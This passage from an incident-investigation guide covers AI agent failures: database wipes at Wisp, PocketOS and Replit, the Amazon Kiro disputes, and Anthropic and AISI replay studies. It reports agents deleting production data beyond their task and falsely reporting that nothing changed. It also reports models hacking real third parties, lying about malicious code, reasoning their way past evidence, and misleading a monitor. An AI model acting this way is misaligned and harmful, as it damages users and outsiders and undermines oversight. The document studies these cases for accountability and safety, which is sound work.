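Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, for Claude to review in a second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

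That is fairly good evidence, with two reservations. Finding the known incidents again is a sensible test, but there were only four, and a scan that catches only 70 percent of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. The first stage also searched for internet access, so it could have missed an agent that did damage entirely inside Anthropic's own network.

Anyone searching old transcripts with an AI model should probably run the search both with and without the agent's reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, one monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions in the incident that worried the company most, because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. In a different incident, the monitor caught the problem only because the agent had written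 about the harm it caused, and it flagged nothing without that text.

A deployer with a few thousand runs can do this on a smaller scale. The list of runs should come from a source such as billing records, which don't depend on anyone's choice of search terms. The investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic's own staff both initially missed activity because it was in transcripts they had not seen. A text filter can then narrow the list, as long as it finds the case that prompted the search. Someone should also read a random sample of the runs the filter rejected. If a sample of 300 contains no cases, the team can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the rejected runs contain one. Among 5,000 rejected runs, that could still leave dozens of cases.

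### A worked list for a deleted database

*How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* is a first-hand account by Wisp, a small company that sells blogging software. A coding agent emptied Wisp's production database but reported, "Prod is completely healthy. No changes made: all read-only." As a result of the wipe, a user who logged back in got a brand-new account.

The list below follows Wisp's investigation and adds records that another company in this position would want. It starts with evidence that a repair would destroy.

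1. Copy the database's internal catalog before restoring a backup. Wisp's catalog showed that the tables were newly created and that the table listing past structural changes was gone. Something had therefore dropped and rebuilt the tables instead of deleting their rows.
2. Save any rows that exist, with their creation times. Wisp's user table had three, all belonging to people who had logged in after the wipe. The earliest dated from 14:33:51 UTC.
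3. Write down what survived. Wisp had lost only the parts of the database managed by Prisma, a tool for changing database structure, while a separate part with months of data was intact. This pointed to a Prisma command.
4. Export the logs of the database server and the hosting provider. Wisp's provider had no record of a restore or maintenance at the time. A server log of connections and commands, if the company keeps one, also shows which account did the damage and when.
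5. Copy the agent's session files off the developer's machine. Wisp searched nearly 2,000 of them for destructive Prisma commands and found one session that fit. At 14:32:39 the agent had run a command that compares database structures and needs a scratch database it can wipe. The agent had given it the production database as scratch space.
6. Copy the folder the agent was working in, including its rule files, and restrict access to the copy. Wisp's folder contained a forgotten file with owner-level production credentials, which the agent had picked up automatically.
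7. Record the model and harness versions, the agent's permission settings and anything that the developer approved during the session.
8. Save the definitions of automated jobs that can change the database. Wisp's production pipeline could run only two safe commands, which helped rule it out.

Wisp calls the transcript "immutable", but it was an ordinary file on a developer's machine, where the agent could run commands. It is believable mainly because it matches the database. The recorded command explains why only the tables managed by Prisma disappeared, and the first new account appeared at 14:33:51, 72 seconds after the command ran. That account shows only that the wipe had happened by then, so Wisp goes slightly too far in treating the two times as confirmation of the exact moment. A server log of the command would have confirmed it.

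## Trace the causes across the agent, the people and the organization

The command that emptied Wisp's database was the last step in a failure that also depended on a forgotten credentials file and a tool that accepted a live database as scratch space. Without a method for finding such conditions, reviewers tend to list the ones they already suspected.

### A framework for agent failures

Ezell and colleagues propose a method built for agents, which sorts causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

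System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it. They include the training data and human feedback, the training methods, the system prompt and the harness. A flaw in one of these can cause many similar incidents, as when a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users.

Contextual factors come from a particular deployment or task. The user's request may be ambiguous or conflict with another instruction. A tool may be unavailable, out of date or far more powerful than the job requires. Information may be missing, wrong or planted by an attacker, as when a web page contains hidden text meant to redirect the agent (a prompt injection).

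Cognitive errors are mistakes the agent makes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting during the run. Ezell and colleagues illustrate them with an agent adding Stripe payments to a website. It might overlook existing code and plan a duplicate (observation), or fail to grasp that a subscription means billing customers repeatedly (understanding). It might build its own card form when Stripe offers a safer one (decision), or leave out the error handling (action).

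The researchers use these human-sounding terms only as labels for visible flaws in behavior, without assuming that a model thinks as people do. They also treat cognitive errors as results of the other two kinds of factor, so a reviewer who writes "the agent misunderstood the task" still has to ask what in the training, the prompt or the tools made the misunderstanding likely. Some causes fit two categories, in which case it makes sense to choose the one that helps identify a fix.

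The framework can't make up for missing records. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a trusted request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The first would be an error of understanding and the second an error of decision, and they might need different remedies.

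### What older methods add

Aviation investigators often use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision and organizational influences. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three categories, of which cognitive errors correspond roughly to unsafe acts and contextual factors to preconditions. They have no separate category for supervision or organizational influences, although they describe the chain of causes as starting with organizational practices. A team that used the three categories as a form could record that an agent had too much access without asking whether managers had pressed someone to grant it. It makes sense to add a heading for the deployer's decisions, covering who approved the access, how much checking managers expected and whether the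 team had enough people to do it.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT safety engineer whose work Ezell and colleagues cite, treats accidents as failures of control more than as chains of errors. Reviewers who follow her approach ask what was supposed to prevent each hazard, who was responsible for that control and why it had seemed good enough. These questions help most when nothing broke, because software can work exactly as designed and still become unsafe when something new starts using it.

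### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking management software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system that PocketOS uses for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single deletion request. The volume held the production data, and deleting it took nine seconds. This also erased the backups, so the newest copy Crane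 could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Reviewers need to test that explanation separately, but they can trace most of the chain of causes without assuming it is true.

| Link in the chain | Kind of factor | Who could have broken it |
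|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a volume without checking what depended on it. | Cognitive error (understanding and decision) | Anthropic, through training; Cursor, through the harness |
| The agent used a token from a file unrelated to its task. | Cognitive error (decision), made possible by excessive access | PocketOS, by storing the token out of the agent's reach; Cursor, by limiting which files the agent can read |
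| Nobody stopped the command before it ran. | System factor (harness) and deployer's settings | Cursor and PocketOS, by requiring approval |
| A token made for managing web domains could delete production data. | Contextual factor (tool access) | Railway, by offering narrower tokens and clearer warnings; PocketOS, by checking the token's scope |
| Railway's interface deleted the volume at once, with no confirmation. | Contextual factor (tool design) | Railway |
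| The backups disappeared from view along with the data. | Contextual factor (tool design) and deployer's planning | Railway, by protecting backups from the same request; PocketOS, by keeping a recent copy elsewhere |

Reviewers can check a table like this by removing one link at a time and asking whether the harm would still have happened. If Railway's interface had delayed the deletion, PocketOS could have undone it. If the backups had stayed visible, the deletion would still have gone through, but the rental companies might have had their records back by Saturday morning. Fixing some links would achieve more than fixing others, which matters when the team chooses corrective actions.

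Some of the causal links are less clear than Crane's account suggests. Crane writes that the agent admitted to violating every safety rule it had, but the rule it quoted at length forbids destructive *git* commands, which change a project's version history. The agent had called a hosting company's interface. A person would probably see that the rule was meant to cover both, but a reviewer should still record that it named only *git* commands.

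Crane also doesn't say whether PocketOS had allowed the agent to run terminal commands without asking. The answer would help divide responsibility for the missing approval between Cursor and PocketOS. Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, advertises guardrails that can stop destructive commands. But in *Critical incident*, a forum thread about a different deletion, Cursor's support staff explained that the protection for files outside a project covers the agent's editing tools and not terminal commands. A customer could easily assume that it covers both.

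Leib (2026) asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment for *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* but printed no reply from either. The public therefore has almost no information about the two parts of the agent that PocketOS did not control.

### What Railway's account changed

Railway's reply differs from Crane's version on the token and the backups. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already create tokens limited to one project and one environment. PocketOS's token was the broadest kind available, with access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave a token too much power.

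Crane was therefore wrong that Railway had no way to limit a token to one environment. But such a token might not have saved the database. Custom domains usually point to a live service, so a token for managing them would probably have needed access to production. Abdelwahab describes no project token that could change domains but not delete volumes. Crane's complaint that tokens could not be limited by type of operation seems correct, except perhaps for the finer permissions Railway gives to outside apps.

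Railway's handling of deletion requests is an example of a control that stopped being adequate. Its dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. Its programming interface had no such delay because its usual callers were automated scripts, which normally delete a volume only when an engineer has written them to. An agent can send the same request because of a bad inference it made seconds earlier. Railway has now added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface too. Abdelwahab says the issue "can't happen moving forward", which is fair for instant, permanent loss through the interface, but an agent with a broad token can still request the deletion.

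The backups turned out to exist, because Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. Its older deletion path had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Leib reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, connecting with Crane. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. A review finished on Saturday would have wrongly recorded that the data was permanently lost and that there was no off-site backup. A better finding is that PocketOS could not see that a usable copy existed, and that more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still had not told Crane whether recovery was possible. Reviewers should date their first findings and revise them when they receive evidence from another party.

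Each company is easier on itself in its account of the incident. Crane calls it a failure of Cursor, Railway and backup design, but doesn't list PocketOS's decision to rely on one provider for its recent backups. Cooper blames a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, though the same statement acknowledges the missing delay. Neither account is dishonest, but a reviewer who read only one would miss about half of the table.

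### Amazon's disputes over blame

In the PocketOS incident, separate companies disagreed about the cause. In Amazon's two disputed incidents, Amazon owned the agent, the infrastructure and the permissions, but people inside the company still gave the press a different account from the official one.

In mid-December 2025, a service that customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, use to track their spending went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave such tools the same permissions as the engineer using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. One senior employee said there had been at least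 two such outages, and called them small but foreseeable.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It said the interruption was brief and affected a single service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. The company had told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon called the involvement of AI a coincidence and rejected as "entirely false" the claim that a second event had affected AWS.

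Amazon has a point about permissions, since a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But the permissions explain only why the deletion was possible. A reviewer would also want to know how often an engineer with this problem would choose to delete and rebuild a live environment. If engineers would rarely do so, the agent's choice made the incident more likely and belongs on the list of causes along with the permissions. Amazon's review is internal, so outsiders can't see whether the reviewers considered this. The company added mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests that it looked further than the phrase "user error" implies.

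The second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping site. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which locked shoppers out of checkout for about six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for a meeting that followed. The note described a "trend of incidents" involving "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other things, and its list of contributing factors included new uses of generative AI that did not yet have established safeguards. According to Roytburg, somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, and the Financial Times saw both versions.

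Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company said the meeting was a routine weekly one and denied introducing a new approval requirement for engineers who work with AI tools. The Financial Times had reported, citing the briefing note, that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior colleague to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

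Much of this can be true at once. Roytburg says the note covers a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's reply is about outages from about one week. "AI-assisted" can also include changes an engineer makes by hand on a tool's advice, which "AI-written code" does not.

Amazon's further statement that the cause of the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept. The tool gave wrong advice based on an outdated wiki, an engineer followed it, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon identifies the last of these as the cause. That may well be the best one to fix, but the wrong advice still made the incident more likely.

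The note's author may have deleted the reference innocently, perhaps after checking the incidents and finding less AI involvement than the first draft described. A company can make such edits less suspicious by keeping earlier drafts of a review and recording who removed a factor and on what evidence.

Neither dispute settles whether AI tools make incidents more frequent. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* reports that the company has seen no compelling evidence that they do, but has released no data for others to check. Answering the question requires comparing the failure rates of similar changes made with and without AI tools. Counting the incidents that involved AI is not enough, because if the tools assist with 60 percent of changes, they will appear in about 60 percent of change-related incidents even if they add no risk.

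The arguments about individual outages leave out the organization's possible role. The Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking adoption. Engineers also told the newspaper that job cuts had left them with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts increased outages, and nothing published shows that the adoption target contributed to any of these incidents. A reviewer could still ask the engineers involved whether they had felt pressure to use the tool or skip a check.

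### When "the AI did it" ends the inquiry

Blaming the agent is comfortable because nobody in the review has to defend a decision. It also makes a better story. The AI Incident Database's entry on PocketOS lists press coverage in which the agent "goes rogue" and "cheerfully admits" what it did. A review that blamed only the agent might have led to replacing the model while leaving the token and the instant deletion in place for the next agent.

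People can blame rogue AI for a failure even when no agent acted. In mid-November 2026, within about a week, outages hit Microsoft's email service, US air traffic systems, several large banks and an internal network at the National Security Agency. On November 17, a Fortune headline described bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI". A day later, *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), also in Fortune, reported that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner had linked the bank and NSA outages to botched security patches. By this account, AI's part came earlier, when new models were finding software flaws so quickly that technical staff installed fixes without enough time to test them. An investigator looking for a rogue agent would have missed the testing problem.

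Rushed patches don't explain all of the week's outages either. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Microsoft blamed two software bugs, one of which had gone unnoticed for three months, and that the Federal Aviation Administration blamed a router in Arkansas. The evidence for the patch explanation is also mostly statements by officials and executives. Until the organizations publish reviews, the patch explanation is a guess, though better supported than the rogue AI one, and reviewers who accept it could also stop investigating too early.

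### When "the operator did it" ends the inquiry

Sometimes the operator gives this answer. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when a setup mistake on a new laptop led it to delete a live website's infrastructure, including a database with years of course data. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that Grigorev later wrote of having "over-relied on the AI agent". By letting it both make and execute the changes, he had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. This self-criticism is useful because it concerns an arrangement that Grigorev had chosen and could change.

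Many operators have much less control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what happens to them. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system similarly protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. One of Elish's cases is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, abruptly leaving the crew to deal with a confusing situation, and much of the later discussion centered on the pilots' mistakes.

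Someone who approves an agent's work can end up in the same position. Amit Shah, the chief executive of a software company, told Forlini that the person approving an AI-recommended patch sees the recommendation but not the systems the patch will touch. If one of those systems then fails, the record contains a human approval, and reviewers can easily conclude that the cause was "operator error."

The Kiro case is hard to classify from the outside. Employees said engineers let the agent work without intervention, which sounds like a choice, but Amazon said the engineer had more permissions than expected. An engineer who didn't know that either could not have weighed the risk properly. Before a review names an operator's decision as a factor, it should establish what the approval screen showed, how many similar requests the operator had handled that day, whether refusing was realistic and whether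 the action could still have been undone. If these conditions gave the operator little chance to make an informed choice, the review should assign the finding to whoever designed the approval step.

### Accountability for an agent nobody can punish

An agent needs no protection from punishment, so reviewers can write more bluntly than they might about a junior engineer that it wrongly assumed the volume belonged to staging. They should still look for the conditions behind the action. It is safer to ask what made the action likely than what made it seem reasonable, because reviewers can test the answer by changing the prompt, the tools or the model and running the task again.

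Accountability has to rest with people, and it is different from blame. An accountable person has to explain a decision and put right whatever depends on it. Whoever issued an access token answers for its scope, and the manager who allowed unattended runs answers for allowing them. Senior staff answer for the targets and staffing that shaped both decisions. Vendors answer for their defaults and for what they led customers to believe about their safeguards. None of this requires punishment, although the US veterans' health system makes a reasonable exception for intentionally unsafe acts. That exception might cover somebody who knowingly disabled a required approval, but reviewers should first find out whether the whole team did the same and whether managers knew.

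The deployer is responsible to its own customers for the entire chain. The rental companies had bought their software from PocketOS, and most had probably never heard of Railway. Crane seems to have accepted this responsibility, and spent Saturday helping them rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane also contacted lawyers. A possible legal claim gives every party a reason to describe its own part narrowly, so a company in this position should get legal advice early on how to keep its list of contributing factors complete.

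Someone at the deploying organization also needs to be responsible for following up on causes that lie with a vendor. PocketOS can't rewrite Railway's permission system, but it can assign one person to ask Railway when it will offer tokens limited to specific operations, and to move the data elsewhere if the answer isn't good enough.

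## Test explanations of why the agent acted as it did

After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only staging. That may be what happened, but the model wrote this afterward because somebody asked for an explanation, so a reviewer needs to test it before reporting it as the cause.

### Why an agent's account is only a hypothesis

A language model generates an explanation of its actions the same way it generates any other text, by continuing the text it receives. When someone asks an agent why it deleted a database, the harness sends the model the transcript and the question, and the model generates an answer that fits both. Often this is a new run, and the transcript is the model's only information about the earlier one. The question also affects the answer, so an angry customer is likely to get an apology.

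In July 2025, during a freeze on changes, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" and that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tested the claim about recovery by trying Replit's rollback feature, and it worked. It's much harder to say what would count as a test of panic, and a reviewer who accepted that explanation would have nothing to change.

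Agents can also give false accounts while they are still working. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. The model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's real open-source project. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent denied any wrongdoing when another user flagged the code. It then replaced the code with a new malicious version while publicly claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake.

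Chain of thought is better evidence than an apology because the model writes it before acting, but it can leave out what mattered. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Those models are old now, but Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's written reasoning was also incomplete in evaluations.

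### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July 2026, Anthropic accepted its models' accounts of their own motives, but it changed its mind six weeks later. Its transcript searches found four incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration.

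| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. | They were part of a simulated internet. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. In the most aggressive run it downloaded user data and deleted an account. | The company was real but belonged to the exercise. |
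| An internal research model | When its target shut down, it attacked neighboring machines and got into one company's system. | They were part of a sealed copy of the internet, until it recognized a real company and stopped. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, tried to abort with a command that didn't work, and broke into an outside machine. | They were part of the exercise. |

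On July 30, when Anthropic knew of three of these incidents, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompts had said the models were offline, and the company argued that the models therefore believed, arguably with good reason, that the real systems were simulations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) withdrew that interpretation. The company found that the models' reasoning was biased: they interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on. It also found recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It conceded that its July report had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs.

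AISI was more careful in its first report on its own incident. In early August, the researchers were not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Any team writing up an incident in the first week can also leave this question open.

The diagnosis affects what an organization fixes. If the July explanation were right, closing the internet connection would have solved most of the problem. The misconfiguration is still a contributing factor in the September explanation, since Anthropic still believes that isolated environments would have prevented the incidents, but the model also needs changes.

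### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

Anthropic's staff started with what the models had written as they worked. At action 81 of its run, Mythos 5 noted that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". In its next block of reasoning, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and not okay, but then said it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. The staff found only three cases in the 1,881-action run where the model clearly labeled new evidence as a sign of the real internet.

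These passages rule out the explanation that the model had no idea such an upload would be wrong. They don't show whether its talk of a simulation caused the upload or merely accompanied it. The July report described much the same passage and concluded that the model had sincerely misunderstood its situation.

The staff also cut the transcript at various points, inserted a question and sampled the model's answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the upload, it acknowledged in up to 88 percent of answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

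The answers also varied with things that should not have mattered. When the question included a promise that operators would not read the reply, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13 to 27 percent. When Mythos 5 admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it took the admission back in 56 percent of cases and stopped or reduced what it was doing in 7 percent.

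Opus 4.7 was easier to push in the other direction. It said yes in 75 percent of samples when asked whether it had authorization to access the real company's system. The researchers then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's production system, and the model conceded every time that the authorization did not. A reviewer could quote either answer as the model's real view. The concession is correct, but it came in response to a pointed question, so it is weak evidence about what the model was doing earlier.

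### Showing the tool results on their own

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognize the real internet, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident by itself. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had labeled 1 percent that way in its reasoning. It had treated 72 percent as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest. The gap was smaller for the internal research model. In the stretch where it debated whether the internet was real, it labeled 31 percent of the evidence as real, while a separate copy labeled 66 percent as real.

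The comparison shows that Mythos 5 was able to recognize the signs, but it probably overstates the bias. The copies had to answer the question, which the original model could pass over. They also had not read the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access, which gave the original model a legitimate reason to discount a realistic web page. Repeating the test with the original prompt attached would help separate the effect of this statement from the effect of the model's own earlier commitments.

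### Replaying the run

Reviewers can replay an incident by running the model again from a chosen point in the transcript. A replay does not depend on the model's account of itself, and it can overturn a finding even when nothing is changed. In July, Anthropic singled out the internal research model for stopping on its own once it recognized a real company, and suggested, with caveats, that more advanced models might respond better. When researchers later replayed up to ten actions from that moment, the model backed off in only 5.5 percent of the replays, so its good behavior in the original run was mostly luck.

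Despite that low figure, the model might usually have stopped before the end. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, about 94 percent of runs would stop within 500 actions. But if the model tends to keep ignoring the evidence once it has ignored it, many runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

An edited replay changes one piece of evidence or instruction before rerunning the agent. Anthropic took Mythos 5 back to the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan and added technical details, such as certificate information, that made the internet look more clearly real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45 percent, the same as before. If the model's talk of simulation had made that action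 possible, weakening the talk should have made the action less common.

Stronger statements did change the model's behavior. When a tool result included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. The researchers also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 40 percent when three turns of its own work came in between, and in none without a reminder.

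Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw it in the other two incidents it studied closely. It matters when designing a replay because an instruction that works when a reviewer adds it at the last moment may do much less at the start of an hours-long run.

Edited replays can also reveal causes in the task itself. When the researchers gave the internal research model a command to end the task if its environment had failed, with no penalty if the reason was valid, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. The lack of this option was therefore probably a contributing factor, and questioning the model about simulations would not have revealed it.

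These experiments start partway through a run, so some of the harmful behavior in the replays may just continue what is already in the transcript. The researchers also had to invent tool results whenever the model acted differently from the original run, and relied on other models to classify most of the output. They trust comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, since a grader that is too strict is equally strict in both conditions.

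### Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 compared

Similar tests on Opus 4.7 supported a different explanation. This model had written openly that its target was a real company, so more evidence of that should have made no difference to its behavior, and it made very little. Opus 4.7 acted against the company's system in about 69 percent of unmodified replays and about 67 percent of replays with an inserted domain record showing that the business had existed for years.

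Evidence about permission had a large effect. When one of the company's own pages carried a banner forbidding access, the rate fell to about 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining actions only read data. An explicit note from the operator brought the rate to zero. The attack seems to have depended on the model's assumption that it had permission, which it questioned only 1.5 percent of the time in replays of key moments. When asked directly what the system was, the model gave on average a 25 percent probability that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, which is substantial doubt given that it was deleting accounts.

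The replays showed a difference between the two incidents that a reviewer could miss by reading only the transcripts, since both could be described as a model mistaking a real target for part of a game. Clearer signs of permission might have prevented much of the Opus 4.7 incident, whereas moderately strong evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did. The difference is less clear-cut than these results suggest, because Anthropic tested the two models with different kinds of evidence, and a sufficiently blunt statement stopped both.

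### AISI's replays of a separate incident

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on the AISI incident. On long tasks, a harness periodically replaces the older part of a transcript with a summary, a step called compaction. The researchers had the model write such a summary just before it submitted the malicious code. They then added up to 16 facts indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and ran 25 replays with each number of facts.

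After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still kept attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. Five of the other six models in the main comparison showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. The result depends partly on the wording of the question, because only three models showed a clear gap when asked whether the maintainer was real instead of whether the attack would harm a real person.

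Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", meaning that how convenient a conclusion is influences whether the model reaches it. The model often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such files. Less capable Anthropic models made such bad arguments less often, so a lack of ability does not explain them. All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

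The errors might all be in the same direction for a more innocent reason, since simulation is a sensible starting assumption in a hacking exercise. But that can't explain why the model kept attacking even when it had written that the attack would hurt a real person. The researchers suspect that training favored finishing the task, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

While preparing their tests, the researchers found that Mythos 5's original summaries described real people as "personas", and they had to correct this wording before they could test anything else. A mistaken description in a summary can affect everything the agent does afterward, so even in an ordinary review, reviewers should compare each summary with the part of the transcript it replaced.

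### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. One tool turns that activity into a paragraph of ordinary language, and another measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated, the first tool rendered an internal signal as "this is real", although the nearby text contained nothing similar.

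This is weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down. The first tool can make things up. Its output also described some follow-up answers as "building a justification for continuing", which may simply describe the text, since the model was writing a justification. Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive on their own. Customers of a closed model can't run these tools, so for most reviewers these limits are mainly a reason to distrust a vendor's finding that rests on the tools alone.

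### A procedure that needs only API access

A deployer that uses the model through the vendor's programming interface (API) can use every other method described here, but it may see less of the model's reasoning, because vendors often give customers only a summary or nothing. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access with visible reasoning for its evaluation of another Claude model (METR, 2026). The review should record whether the reviewers saw the full reasoning, a summary, or none.

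1. Write down the agent's explanation and at least one rival. For each, name a fact that would change the agent's behavior if the explanation were right.
2. Rebuild the input as it stood just before the harmful action, with the same model version, system prompt, tool definitions and settings. Disconnect the real tools, so that the model can request an action but nothing carries it out.
3. Define the harmful action as a specific tool call before running anything, and count tool calls instead of judging the model's tone.
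4. Replay the unchanged version at least 20 times. If the action almost never recurs, either it was rare or the rebuilt input is missing something, and edits that are supposed to reduce it will tell the team very little.
5. Change one fact where it originally appeared and run the same number of replays. Run a third set with an irrelevant change of similar length. In Anthropic's tests, even a neutral sentence added to the internal research model's reasoning was followed by it backing off in 14 percent of replays, up from 5.5 percent.
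6. Ask the model questions only in separate copies of the run, so that the questions can't influence the replays. Use several wordings, at least one of which doesn't suggest an answer.
7. Repeat any important result from a different point in the transcript.

Checking only the model's next action is often enough to test an explanation, and it avoids inventing tool results. If the harm takes several steps, somebody has to write believable results for each new tool call or have another model write them.

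### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an agent is clearing space on a company's server and deletes a folder of signed customer contracts. When asked why, it says that the folder's name, "export-tmp", made the contents look temporary. A reviewer notices that, under the agent's standing instructions, the task isn't finished until the disk is less than 80 percent full. The team replays each version 20 times.

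| Version | Replays with the deletion | Range for the underlying rate (95 percent confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 of 20 | 58 to 92 percent |
| Folder renamed "signed-contracts" | 15 of 20 | 53 to 89 percent |
| Disk target removed | 3 of 20 | 5 to 36 percent |

The unchanged replays show that the agent will usually delete the files again from this point in the run. They don't show that it deletes customer files in 80 percent of its cleaning jobs, because most jobs may never reach this point. The two rates can be very different. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 full runs, but persisted in every replay that started just before the attack and added 16 facts against it.

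Renaming the folder barely changed the count, so the agent's own explanation has little support. There were too few replays to rule it out, however, and the results are compatible with anything from a 30-point fall in the deletion rate to a 20-point rise. The team would need about 140 replays of each version to have a good chance of detecting a 15-point fall, and it would usually learn more by testing another explanation.

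Removing the disk target cut the number of replays that ended in deletion from 16 to three. If the target made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in about one in 10,000 comparisons. The effect is plausibly between 35 and 80 percentage points. Reviewers can say with some confidence that the target contributed to the deletion. They shouldn't say that the agent "wanted" to hit the target. They also shouldn't say that the target was the only cause, since three replays ended in deletion without it.

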